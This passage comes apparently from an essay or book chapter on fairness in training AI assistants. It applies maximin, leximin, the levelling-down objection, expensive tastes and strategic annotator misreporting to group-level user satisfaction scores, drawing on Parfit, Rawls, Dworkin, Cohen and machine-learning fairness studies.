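Sen's complaint about numbers may be the only one that applies to a simple dispute over reply length. Suppose 99% of users like short replies and 1% like thorough ones, and everyone scores 1 for the kind they like and 0 for the other. Maximin requires half of the replies to be short. Compared with always giving short replies, this gains each minority user half a point and loses each majority user the same amount. But 99 people lose for each one who gains, and the average falls from 0.99 to 0.5. With a 60–40 split,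 it would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5. The objection is therefore strongest for small minorities, and an assistant with millions of users will have many such groups. Halving the majority's satisfaction seems excessive when users who want a thorough reply can often just ask for one.

In medical or crisis conversations, the worst-off group may have much more to gain. If one policy would persuade some users to stop taking a medicine they need and another would not, protecting them is a large benefit and the objection doesn't apply. But gains can be small even when the stakes are high. Suppose a few users find any discussion of medication distressing. Refusing all questions about doses raises their score from 2 to 2.1, but lowers the score of patients and carers who need the information from 8 to 3. Maximin favours refusing. This is much like Harsanyi's antibiotic case, and the result is worse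 because the subject is serious.

Mixing policies can make the choice less extreme, as the blend of B and E did, but only when the mixture gives the worst-off group more than either policy alone. No blend of B and D does this, so maximin requires adopting D in full. A criterion that gives the worst off only limited priority could stop short of that.

A developer could try to repair maximin by treating two policies as tied if their lowest scores are within, say, 0.2 of each other, and then choosing the one with the higher average. This rule picks B over D, but its pairwise choices can form a cycle. For example, three policies could have lowest scores of 4, 4.15 and 4.3 and averages of 6, 5.5 and 5. The first beats the second on average, the second beats the third on average, and the third beats the first because its lowest score is 0.3 higher. The developer can avoid the cycle by first finding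 how high training can raise the lowest score, and then choosing the policy with the best average among all those whose lowest score is within 0.2 of that maximum. With policies A to D, this guarantees a minimum of 3.9 and selects B.

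## Levelling down

Moving from policy B to policy D gives Group 3 a tenth of a point, but some changes that make a society or a set of users more equal help nobody. Such changes are the basis of a separate objection to egalitarian views.

### Parfit's objection

Parfit distinguished two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for some other reason, usually that treating people unequally would be unjust.

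He objects to the telic view. If inequality is bad in itself, anything that removes it makes things better in one respect. Suppose a natural disaster destroys the extra resources of everyone who is better off, and nobody else gains. A telic egalitarian has to say that the disaster was good in one way, because it removed the inequality. Those who also regret inequalities in people's natural endowments have to say the same about blinding everyone who can see, though this would not help the blind. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. The philosopher Larry Temkin notes that opponents of equality had relied on the idea long before it had a name.

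### Replies

Few egalitarians care only about equality. Parfit compares an outcome in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. Someone who valued only equality would prefer the first. A pluralist, who also wants people to be better off, would prefer the second, because the gain is large and the inequality slight. Pluralists can therefore oppose levelling down all things considered. Parfit replies that they must still think it good in one way, and that this is already hard to believe. The overall ranking of outcomes matters more to a developer, and a pluralist's overall ranking may be sensible.

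In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that we can resist the objection by resisting the assumption behind it, which he calls the Slogan. His wording, given by Crisp in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, is roughly that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. The Slogan would also rule out ideals such as desert. Many people think it is in one way bad if a cruel person flourishes, even if this is worse for nobody.

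Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan, arguing that we can explain the value of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights by their importance to particular people, but cannot explain the value of equal outcomes that way. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) bases the objection on a narrower claim about how an ideal ties value to individuals. One could then care about desert, which concerns what a particular person should get, and still see nothing good in levelling down. Even if Temkin is right about desert, it is hard to say what would be good about giving Groups 1 and 2 worse replies while Group 3's replies stay the same.

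Deontic egalitarians avoid the levelling down objection, because they can hold that we have a reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. But they have less to say about inequality that nobody caused. Parfit imagines two halves of the world, unaware of each other, with one half at a well-being level of 100 and the other at 200. A deontic egalitarian can't say it would be better if everyone were at 145, since nobody has acted unjustly. This limitation matters little for an assistant, because its developer chooses how well each group fares.

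Levelling down can also have good effects. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The suspension didn't give those couples licences, but it put pressure on the state to change the law. A developer might likewise hold back a better assistant until it works well for every group. And if users compete for the same jobs, giving some of them less help with their applications may benefit the others. In both cases people benefit, so the objection doesn't apply, though satisfaction scores might not reflect this.

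### Which criteria prefer C to B

Moving from B to C is a clear case of levelling down. Group 1 falls from 7 to 4 and Group 2 from 6 to 4, while Group 3 stays at 4. Ranking policies by how equal their scores are puts C above B. Maximin ranks the two equally, so it permits levelling down but never requires it. Leximin, the average criterion and the priority view all rank B above C.

Leximin prefers the better policy in every such case. Suppose π is a Pareto improvement on π′.

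1. Take the k groups with the lowest scores under π. None of them scores above s₍ₖ₎(π) under π, and none does better under π′ than under π.
2. So at least k groups score s₍ₖ₎(π) or less under π′, which means that s₍ₖ₎(π′) ≤ s₍ₖ₎(π). This holds for every k.
3. The two ordered lists can't be identical, because the scores under π have a higher total.
4. At the first position where the lists differ, π therefore has the higher score, and leximin ranks it above π′.

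Strictly, then, the objection does not apply to leximin. Leximin prefers D to B, but Group 3 gains from that move, so the complaint there is about large losses for a small gain. The objection could still apply to someone's reasons for adopting leximin. Parfit thought that Rawls's theory rested partly on an objection to natural inequality. Anyone who supports leximin because inequality is bad in itself has to answer the levelling-down objection, but someone who supports it because the worst off have the strongest claim to help does not.

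### How training can bring it back

A developer who requires every group to have the same score can make everyone worse off. Suppose policy E is available again. The blend of three-quarters B and one-quarter E then gives the groups 5.75, 5.25 and 5.25. The only blends of the five policies that give exactly equal scores are those made from C and D. The best of these is D alone, which gives every group 4.1, more than a point less than it would get from the blend of B and E. Allowing a gap of half a point would avoid this loss.

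Penalising the gap is more flexible. Suppose the developer maximises

average − λ × (highest group score − lowest group score)

Lowering Group 1's score under B from 7 to 6 would reduce the average by 0.7 and the gap by 1. If λ is above 0.7, the objective favours this change even though nobody gains. In general, it favours lowering the most satisfied group's score whenever λ exceeds that group's share of users. If the group makes up 1% of users, any λ above 0.01 is enough.

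The KL penalty can also make plain maximin favour the worse policy. Suppose B is further than C from the starting policy, and the penalty is 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. Subtracting the penalty from each policy's lowest score gives 3.5 for B and 3.7 for C, so training prefers C. Using a cap on the distance instead would leave the two tied. Keeping the penalty but adding a tenth of the average score to the objective would put B ahead, by 4.15 to 4.10.

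Stopping training early has a similar effect if the developer decides when to stop by looking at the gap between groups. Suppose two groups both score 3 at the start, then 6 and 5, and finally 8 and 6. The gap is smallest at the start, when both groups are worst off. A developer who kept the version with the best score for the lower-scoring group would choose the last one.

### Evidence from image classifiers and advertising

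Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. When doing more of this would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close the gap by reclassifying white patients whose risk is uncertain as low risk. The system then misses more cancers in white patients and finds no more in Black patients.

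Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. If software has to equalise results for two groups while losing as little accuracy as possible, the best method is often to change the most uncertain decisions in both. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that they reached parity partly by lowering results for the better-off group. Developers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers can't see that one group's results got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for every group instead, which is similar to putting a floor under the average.

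Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme version in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They trained models to recognise features such as glasses or a smile in photographs of celebrities, and compared results for people labelled male with those for everyone else. The table shows the effect of penalising the gap between the two groups in how often the model detected a feature that was present.

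| | Ordinary training | With a gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, better-served group | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| Detection rate, worse-served group | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Gap | 12.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy for the less accurate group | 90.1% | 87.9% |

The gap shrank by more than two-thirds, but the model got worse at detecting features in both groups. Zietlow and colleagues explain that large models fit their training data almost perfectly, so there is hardly any gap to correct during training. The gap appears on new images, and one easy way to narrow it is to make the model worse in general, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

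More recent tests have found the same problem with worst-group training. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. A gap penalty left both groups worse off on five of the datasets. So did GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, as Ramesh and colleagues' method does for language models. Some of the drops were small: on the celebrity photographs, GroupDRO lowered the worse-served group's accuracy only from 83.8% to 83.5%. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique that ignores group membership, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets.

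The two failures have different causes. A gap penalty can favour a worse model by design. A method that actually maximised the lowest group's accuracy could not leave that group worse off than ordinary training would, because the ordinarily trained model was one of the options. GroupDRO's results are therefore stronger evidence against the training method than against maximin.

Levelling down has also occurred in a system in public use. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show ads for opportunities more evenly across groups. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. In simulations of ad delivery, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness requirement made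 men worse off and left women no better off. Holding the total number of important ads constant prevented this but left the platform worse off.

### Evidence from language models

The results for language models are more encouraging so far. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that receive information about each user, such as their past choices. It compared ordinary training, training with a fairness penalty, training that gives some data extra weight, and a new method, also called PAFO. The new method trains a reward model for each group and then teaches a single model to imitate them all. The figures are the percentages of choices that each model predicted correctly on two benchmarks.

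| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Fairness penalty | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

None of the three levelled down. Reweighting lowered the majority's score on DSP by 2.4 points but raised the minority's by 41. One likely reason is that the minority scored only 31.5% under ordinary training, which left plenty of room to improve. These models could also predict different choices for different users, which a single policy that treats everyone alike cannot do, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

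*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) applied a worst-off rule to an earlier stage, in which software splits text into the pieces that a language model reads. Speakers of some languages pay more because their text splits into more pieces. At each step, the method helps whichever language is then worst served. The resulting models' accuracy changed by no more than the margin of error in nearly all of the 22 languages.

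In one of Srewa and colleagues' tests, training under the minimum rule lowered both the mean and the lowest group score. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether every group's score fell.

### Checking a trained assistant

A developer should look at every group's result, because neither the gap nor the lowest score would distinguish levelling down from real help. Tan and colleagues' test is whether any group does worse than under a well-tuned ordinary model. This test is too strict for an assistant, because a developer using it would reject B in favour of A, even though Group 3 does better under B. A loss for Group 1 is levelling down only if the other groups could have kept their scores without it. The developer can check this by holding the other groups' scores at their current level and training further to raise Group 1's. If that works, the first policy left Group 1 less satisfied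 than it needed to be.

To check for levelling down, members of each group compare replies from the old and new policies. The warning sign is that at least one group prefers the old policy and no group prefers the new one. This doesn't require comparing one group's satisfaction with another's, so ordinary preference data works reasonably well here, unlike for identifying who is worst off. The check needs a fair amount of data. With 2,500 comparisons in a group, the standard error of a win rate is one percentage point, so a drop from 50% to 48% would be barely distinguishable from chance.

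Developers should test for levelling down with new prompts and new annotators. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a method called DFR helped both groups on all seven datasets when they measured it on the data used to select models, but on only two when they used fresh data. Developers should also count refusals, because an assistant can narrow the gap between two groups by answering fewer questions from both.

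## Expensive tastes and users who are hard to please

Comparing every group's results can show whether helping one group has lowered the others' results more than necessary, but not why the lowest-scoring group scores so low. Maximin gives that group priority whatever the reason. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people who are hard to satisfy have a claim to more.

### From Arrow's claret to Dworkin's Louis

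In his 1973 review of Rawls's book, Arrow described one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret made before the insect phylloxera ruined French vineyards in the nineteenth century. Rawls compared people by their primary goods, so he would count these two as equally well off if they had the same income. Arrow raised this as a problem for Rawls because one of them is miserable.

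The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the same food and drink to argue the opposite. In *What Is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981), a man called Louis deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and then needs them to be as satisfied as other people. A society that equalised satisfaction would have to give Louis extra money at everyone else's expense. Dworkin thought that equality did not entitle Louis to this money, and concluded that we should compare people's resources instead of their satisfaction.

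Maximin can favour Louis too. Suppose he and his neighbours have the same income and are equally satisfied until he acquires his expensive taste. His satisfaction then falls below theirs because he is harder to please, and maximin entitles him to more money until he is no longer the worst off.

A developer doesn't hand out money to users, so for an assistant, a taste is expensive when satisfying it means giving many other users replies they like less. Whether a taste is expensive therefore depends on what those users want. A liking for thorough replies is expensive if 95% of users like short ones, but not if 95% like thorough ones.

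### Responsibility, urgency and luck

Rawls answered Arrow in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He argued that people help form their own tastes, and that those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect. He thought it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of a lack of foresight. On this view, society owes each person a fair share of primary goods, people are responsible for fitting their aims to that share, and wanting something intensely doesn't give anyone a claim to it.

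This reply doesn't cover Arrow's other example, a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as anyone else, because that need has nothing to do with foresight. Arrow added that if Rawls counted health as a primary good, he would have to say how much wealth makes up for a given loss of health, which raises the old problem of people's differing utilities. Rawls set special health needs aside in his essay, though he suggested that Sen's idea of comparing what people are able to do might help with them.

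A developer could follow Rawls by measuring things nearly every user needs, such as accurate answers in a language they read well, and expecting users to adapt to the assistant's tone or ask for a different one. That seems fair to someone who merely finds the tone too cheerful. A blind user whose screen reader garbles tables is more like the haemophiliac, because the same reply helps them much less than other users.

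Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, separates how much someone wants a thing from how strong a claim they have to it. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Strangers have less reason to help with the monument than to help him get enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice. A user might care more about the assistant's jokes than about whether it gets a medicine's dose right, but the developer has more reason to ask other users to give something up so that the dose is right. Users' comparisons of replies show only what they prefer, so someone else has to judge what is urgent. Scanlon thought we do make such judgements, though he found the reasons for relying on them inconclusive and possibly circular.

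Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that Louis has no claim, but only because Louis chose his taste. Cohen imagines Fred, who loves fishing and can afford it, and Paul, who loves photography and can't. Paul can't help hating fishing. On Dworkin's view Paul has no complaint, since he could afford to fish as easily as Fred. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. Fishing may be cheap only because so many people do it, and people with unusual tastes typically regret the expense, not the taste.

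Scanlon held that the origin of an interest doesn't affect the strength of its claim. Cohen replied with an example of two people who share an expensive interest and can't get rid of it. One developed it deliberately, knowing the cost, while the other acquired it unknowingly or before it became expensive. Cohen thinks justice gives the second person a better claim to help, which seems right.

Cohen's view suits users with minority tastes, since nobody chooses how many other people share their preferences. But applying it requires knowing how people acquired their tastes. Developers rarely know this and could find out only by asking intrusive questions.

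### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose four groups each score 3 under the current policy, for different reasons.

| Reason for the low score | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Users with dyslexia can't follow long paragraphs | Changing how the assistant writes |
| Demanding taste | Literary critics find ordinary prose unbearable | A setting for style |
| Noisy ratings | Annotators in a hurry choose almost at random | Better data |
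| Under-reporting | Members claim to be dissatisfied to gain influence | A rule that doesn't reward this |

Maximin gives all four groups the same priority. The first group has a strong claim to it, and the second has a weaker one. For the other two, the score of 3 doesn't accurately measure satisfaction.

Users can also give high scores and still be in need. Cohen mentions Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is very happy but should still get a wheelchair. Prospect's review of *Sovereign Virtue*, a later book by Dworkin, cites Sen's observation that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do, so satisfying men takes more resources. Users accustomed to software that barely handles their language might give an 8 to a reply that others would give a 5. Under maximin, people with higher expectations would then take priority over them.

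### A group that nothing pleases

Arrow also described a person who gets little pleasure from anything. Under maximin, this person may determine how a society distributes income, even though more income hardly helps them.

The equivalent for an assistant is a group of users whose score no available policy can raise above 3. Suppose this group makes up 5% of users and scores 2.9 under policy P, while everyone else scores 9. Policy Q would raise the group to 3 and lower everyone else to 5. Maximin picks Q, so 95% of users lose four points each so that the other 5% can gain a tenth of a point each. It would pick Q even if everyone else fell to 3.1, because the lowest score would still be 3, compared with 2.9 under P.

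Minimising the largest regret avoids this. A group's regret is the gap between its score and the best score that any available policy could give it. P leaves the group with a regret of 0.1, while Q leaves everyone else with a regret of 4, so P is better by this rule.

Louis differs because claret does satisfy him. Suppose the 5% are connoisseurs who score 3 under policy P but would score 8 under policy R, which gives everyone else a 5.

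| The 5% | Policy | Their score | Everyone else's score | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be pleased | P | 2.9 | 9 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Can't be pleased | Q | 3 | 5 | 4.9 | 4 |
| Connoisseurs | P | 3 | 9 | 8.7 | 5 |
| Connoisseurs | R | 8 | 5 | 5.2 | 4 |

Here minimising regret favours R, just as maximin does. If training could blend the two policies, minimising regret would mean using R a little over half the time. Measuring regret therefore protects other users from people who can't be satisfied, but not from people the developer can satisfy by making the assistant much worse for everyone else.

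Dworkin raised a deeper difficulty for a related proposal, to make people equal in how much they have reason to regret. Almost anyone could regret not having more, so only regrets about things a person could fairly have had should count. But we can't measure those regrets until we know what a fair share is. In training, regret is the gap between a group's score and the score it would get if the developer ignored all other users, which no group can fairly expect.

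Regret also doesn't show why a group's best score is only 3. Some users may believe that no machine should write poetry and give every poem the lowest mark. Cohen came to think that people have a claim to compensation only for disadvantages they didn't choose and would choose not to suffer. He was responding to Scanlon's example of believers whose religion makes them feel guilty, and who think they ought to feel that way. The opponents of machine poetry are similar, since they would not want to start enjoying it. But regret is just as small for the users mentioned earlier whose language the assistant handles poorly, because switching to Q would hardly help them. Their claim is strong, and they need a model trained on more text in their language.

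### Noisy groups

Noisy ratings can also misdirect worst-group training. If a group chooses at random, training can't reduce its high loss, but can still put most of the weight on that group and too little on groups it could help.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example with one noise-free group and one whose noise adds 0.25 to any model's error. Minimising the highest error leaves the noise-free group with 0.21 more error than the best available model would give it. Regret is this excess error, and minimising the largest regret keeps it to 0.03 or less for each group. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) describes the same problem when researchers combine studies from several sites, because a few noisy sites can dominate the result.

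To correct for this, a developer has to know how low each group's loss could go. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate this minimum for each group and train on the amount by which the group's loss exceeds it. They show that errors in these estimates have a limited effect on training. But the correction isn't always an improvement. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* itself includes a case in which minimising the highest error is arguably better.

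A few extreme examples can cause problems even within a group. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that such examples tend to dominate worst-case training. It mentions a remedy called DORO, which discards some of the examples with the highest losses. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead uses a carefully labelled sample to decide how much weight to give other examples. Its method gave nearly all mislabelled examples from minority groups weights close to zero. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell only slightly, even when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the labels in part of the data.

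These remedies make sense when there is a correct label, such as whether a photograph shows a bird on land or on water. Preferences have no correct label, and a user with unusual tastes also produces high losses. Discarding the highest losses could therefore remove the people worst-group training is supposed to help. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) proves that an efficient method can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group result however the labels are corrupted, but the proof covers only a single artificial neuron, which is far simpler than an assistant.

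*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotators' answers express no real preference, and that developers should separate missing preferences from differing ones before combining the answers. Developers could easily miss the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved a reward model's signal but hardly changed its accuracy on the standard test. With half of the labels corrupted, picking the reply with the highest reward was no better than picking at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of replies to choose from increased.

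### Users who understate their satisfaction

Under maximin, a group can easily gain influence by underrating every policy. With the four policies from the first section, maximin picks D and everyone scores 4.1. If the members of Group 1 take four points off all their ratings, they report 5, 3, 0 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D. The lowest reported scores are then 2, 3, 0 and 0.1, so maximin picks B, and Group 1's real satisfaction rises from 4.1 to 7. Under the average criterion, the lower ratings don't change which policy is picked, because they reduce every policy's average by the same 2.8 points.

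People can also manipulate training that uses only choices between replies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for MaxMin-RLHF with an example of two people and two replies. To make the example concrete, suppose the replies differ in brevity and warmth. Reply a has half a unit of each, and reply b has three-quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. Ann cares only about brevity, so she values a at 1/2 and b at 3/4. Bob cares equally about both, so he values a at 1/2 and b at 3/8.

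- If both are honest, the lowest scores are 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so maximin picks a.
- If Ann answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, her apparent score for a falls to 0. The lowest scores are now 0 for a and 3/8 for b, so maximin picks b.

Ann gains a quarter of a point by lying, and Bob loses an eighth. If training could mix the replies, the assistant would give reply b about 57% of the time, and Ann would still gain by lying.

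Under the average criterion, users can gain from a different kind of lie, exaggerating how much better one reply is than another. In another example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one person slightly prefers a reply that is useless to everyone else, and pretends to care enormously about a feature of it that in fact matters to nobody. Zhong and colleagues' average-based method then chooses that reply, and average satisfaction falls almost to zero.

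Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method under which annotators can never gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators. The proof relies on a theorem about voting. When there are at least three options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options. A rule that uses chance can also pick at random among rules of these kinds.

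One proposed partial remedy is to estimate how much each annotator cares about each feature and use the median for each feature. Someone who is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. If training can adjust every feature independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks as annotators supply more comparisons. But the median follows the majority on every feature, so a group making up 10% of annotators would usually have little effect on it. A developer who chose maximin to protect small groups would lose most of that protection by using the median.

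These results show what could happen but don't measure how often annotators lie. One user among millions has little to gain from lying, but a political campaign or a firm that supplies many annotators might gain more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have reason to act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Rawls wanted principles of justice to be public, but a developer who announces that the lowest score has priority also tells organised groups how to gain influence.

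### Tastes that come from using the assistant

Some users get their expectations from the assistant itself. Ordinary criticism may seem harsh to someone who has spent a year with an assistant that praises every draft. People who have built their work around detailed replies may be angry when an update makes the replies shorter.

It would be hard to hold these users responsible. Cohen thinks people have less cause for complaint the more relevant information they had when they chose, and few users can foresee how an assistant will change their tastes or what the next update will do. Those who relied on detailed replies are like the person in Cohen's example whose interest became expensive only later. Even Rawls's argument supports them to some extent, because they adapted to what they could reasonably expect, as he asks people to do, and then the developer changed the assistant.

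That doesn't oblige the developer to satisfy the taste forever. Cohen holds that someone who couldn't have avoided a disadvantage but can now overcome it is owed help overcoming it, and is owed lasting compensation only if that would cost less than the help. A developer could help users adjust by announcing changes early and keeping the old version available for a few months. Helping them adjust seems especially sensible when the taste is for praise, because more praise would probably strengthen it.

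Developers can also lower users' expectations. Cohen observes that you can satisfy more of your preferences by acquiring ones that are easier to satisfy. A developer could therefore raise the lowest group score by getting that group's users to expect less, and neither maximin nor the average criterion would distinguish this from giving them better replies.

### Strong feelings and the average

The average criterion is also biased, towards people who feel strongly. Arrow pointed out that maximising total satisfaction would mean shifting wealth to whoever is most sensitive to it, and that utilitarians usually avoid this conclusion by assuming that everyone has the same utility function. Sen's pleasure-wizard, who gets more utility than others from the same income, is an extreme example. If 20% of an assistant's users like thorough replies and 80% like short ones, the average favours thorough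 replies when length matters more than four times as much to each user in the minority as to each user in the majority.

That may be right if the minority has more at stake, but some people just express themselves more strongly. An average of fitted scores also gives hurried annotators too little weight, as the earlier example showed, while training that prioritizes the highest loss gives them too much.

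Maximizing average satisfaction would mean giving Louis nothing extra if the money would do more for other people's satisfaction. It would also mean refusing a person with a disability if their treatment cost a great deal and helped only a little. Cohen contrasts a patient who needs kidney dialysis with a shopper who wastes money at an expensive grocer because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Both need about twice the usual resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare, but only the shopper could easily have avoided this, and a sum of satisfaction doesn't reflect that difference. A developer who wants to treat such users differently could first set minimum standards for accessibility and language coverage, then use group scores only to settle matters of style.

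## How the groups are drawn and whether one policy must treat them alike

A developer who uses group scores to make decisions about style must first decide who belongs to which group. That choice can change which policy gives the worst-off group the highest score, even when no user's satisfaction changes.

### Regrouping the same users

In the example of the four policies, the three groups made up 70%, 20% and 10% of users. Suppose the developer merges Groups 2 and 3 and gives the new group the average score of its members. That score is (20 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 30 = 4.67 under policy A and 5.33 under policy B. The table shows each policy's lowest group score under five groupings of the same people.

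| Grouping | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 | D |
| Groups 1 and 2 merged | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 | D |
| Groups 2 and 3 merged | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4 | 4.1 | B |
| Groups 1 and 3 merged | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4.1 | A (by leximin) |
| Everyone in one group | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4 | 4.1 | A |

When Groups 1 and 3 merge, Group 2 has the lowest score under both policies, and that score is the same under A and B. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of A because the merged group scores 8.1 under A and 6.6 under B. The members of Group 3 are as unhappy with A as before, but their score of 2 is now averaged into the 8.1.

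Splitting a group can also change which policy leximin picks. If half of Group 3 scores 3 under D and the other half scores 5.2, while both halves score 4 under B, then D's lowest score is 3 and leximin picks B.

The average over users has the advantage of staying the same however the developer draws the groups, because each group is weighted by its share of users. Most of the alternatives depend on the grouping. If every group gets equal weight, A and B tie with three groups, but A wins if Groups 2 and 3 are merged, and B wins if Groups 1 and 2 are merged. The priority view with a = 1 narrowly favours B with three groups but favours A if Groups 2 and 3 are merged. The developer can avoid this dependence by applying the priority formula to individual users.

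Merging groups never lowers the lowest group score, because a merged group's average lies between the averages of its parts. A developer who publishes that score can therefore raise it by using broader groups, without changing the assistant.

### Individuals or a class

The philosopher J. E. J. Altham raised this problem for Rawls in 1973. According to *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* (Edward 2026), Altham compared the effects of two economies on three social groups. The difference principle favoured the second economy, but when Altham merged two of the groups, it favoured the first.

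Rawls compared representative positions, such as that of a typical unskilled worker, even though comparing individuals would avoid the problem. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) quotes his statement that the least advantaged are not "literally the worst off individual". He suggested counting as least advantaged everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less than the average unskilled worker. Gains and losses within this class could offset each other, but the class as a whole had priority over everyone above it. Rawls admitted that any cutoff was somewhat ad hoc.

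Tungodden and Vallentyne show that many cutoffs leave little room for such offsetting. Suppose the least advantaged are everyone with a below-average score, and compare three policies for three users:

- Policy J gives them 1, 4 and 10. The average is 5, so the first two users are the least advantaged.
- Policy K gives them 1.1, 4.1 and 4.1. The first two users do better than under J. The third is not below average under either policy, so K is more just than J.
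- Policy L gives them 1.2, 2 and 2. Only the first user is below average under K or L, and that user does better under L, so L is more just than K.

Anyone who accepts both steps cannot consistently rank J above L. Yet in the move from J to L, the second user, who was among the least advantaged under J, loses two points so that the first can gain a fifth of a point. This is close to leximin, although the rule started with a whole class of people. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove a similar result for any cutoff that meets three conditions. The cutoff must not fall when everyone does at least as well, must exclude the best off (unless all are equal), and must include everyone else if the best off become rich enough.

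They also describe ways to avoid this problem. One is to count benefits only up to a cutoff tied to the lowest level, such as twice that level. Another is to use a fixed cutoff. With a fixed cutoff of 10, three people with 1, 10 and 10 have a total of 21, which is more than the 20 of three people with 2, 9 and 9, even though the worst-off person has less.

A developer could also maximise the average satisfaction of the lowest-scoring tenth of users, whoever they are. Tungodden and Vallentyne's proof does not cover this rule, because making the best-off users happier would not push anyone else into the bottom tenth. If all members of a group have the group's score, the bottom tenth under A and B is Group 3, so the rule picks D. But if the developer uses the bottom 10.5% to 40% of users (the lower figure is approximate), the rule picks B, and above 40% it picks A. The percentage is as ad hoc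 as Rawls's cutoffs, and the developer would have to estimate individual users' satisfaction to apply the rule. Still, the percentage is a single number the developer can publish, and nobody can change the result by relabelling people.

Edward also reports that Derek Parfit and John Broome object to talking about "the worst off" as if they were always the same people. Three imaginary constitutions for India in 1800 illustrate the objection.

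| Constitution | Indians | British |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 |

The difference principle favours the third constitution, where nobody has less than 115. But the British are worst off under the second and the Indians under the third, so no group is worst off under both. Moving from the second to the third, the Indians lose 5 and the British gain 30. Parfit and Broome thought we would have to compare these interests directly, and doubted that the third constitution was better if there were many more Indians. Similarly, when a developer announces that a new policy is "better for the worst-off group", the people who were worst off before may have gained while the people now at the bottom lost.

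### Labels, clusters and single users

Developers can group users by demographics, such as age or country, which lets outsiders understand the groups and check the results. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that people who share a label often disagree, and that a label's meaning can change between surveys or settings. They think demographic groups are best for defining and checking whom a model serves, but a poor basis for assuming what their members want.

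Averages for broad demographic groups can hide large differences within them. Suppose older men and younger women score 9, while younger men and older women score 3, and all four groups are the same size. Then men, women, older users and younger users all average 6, and a developer who checks age and gender separately will find nothing wrong.

Narrow groups have too little data. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons between an old policy and a new one, divided evenly among the 96 combinations of six age bands, two genders and eight religions. Each group then has about 104 comparisons, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points. Even if every group liked both policies equally, the lowest of the 96 win rates would typically be around 38%. Worst-group training might then focus mostly on a group whose low win rate was due to chance.

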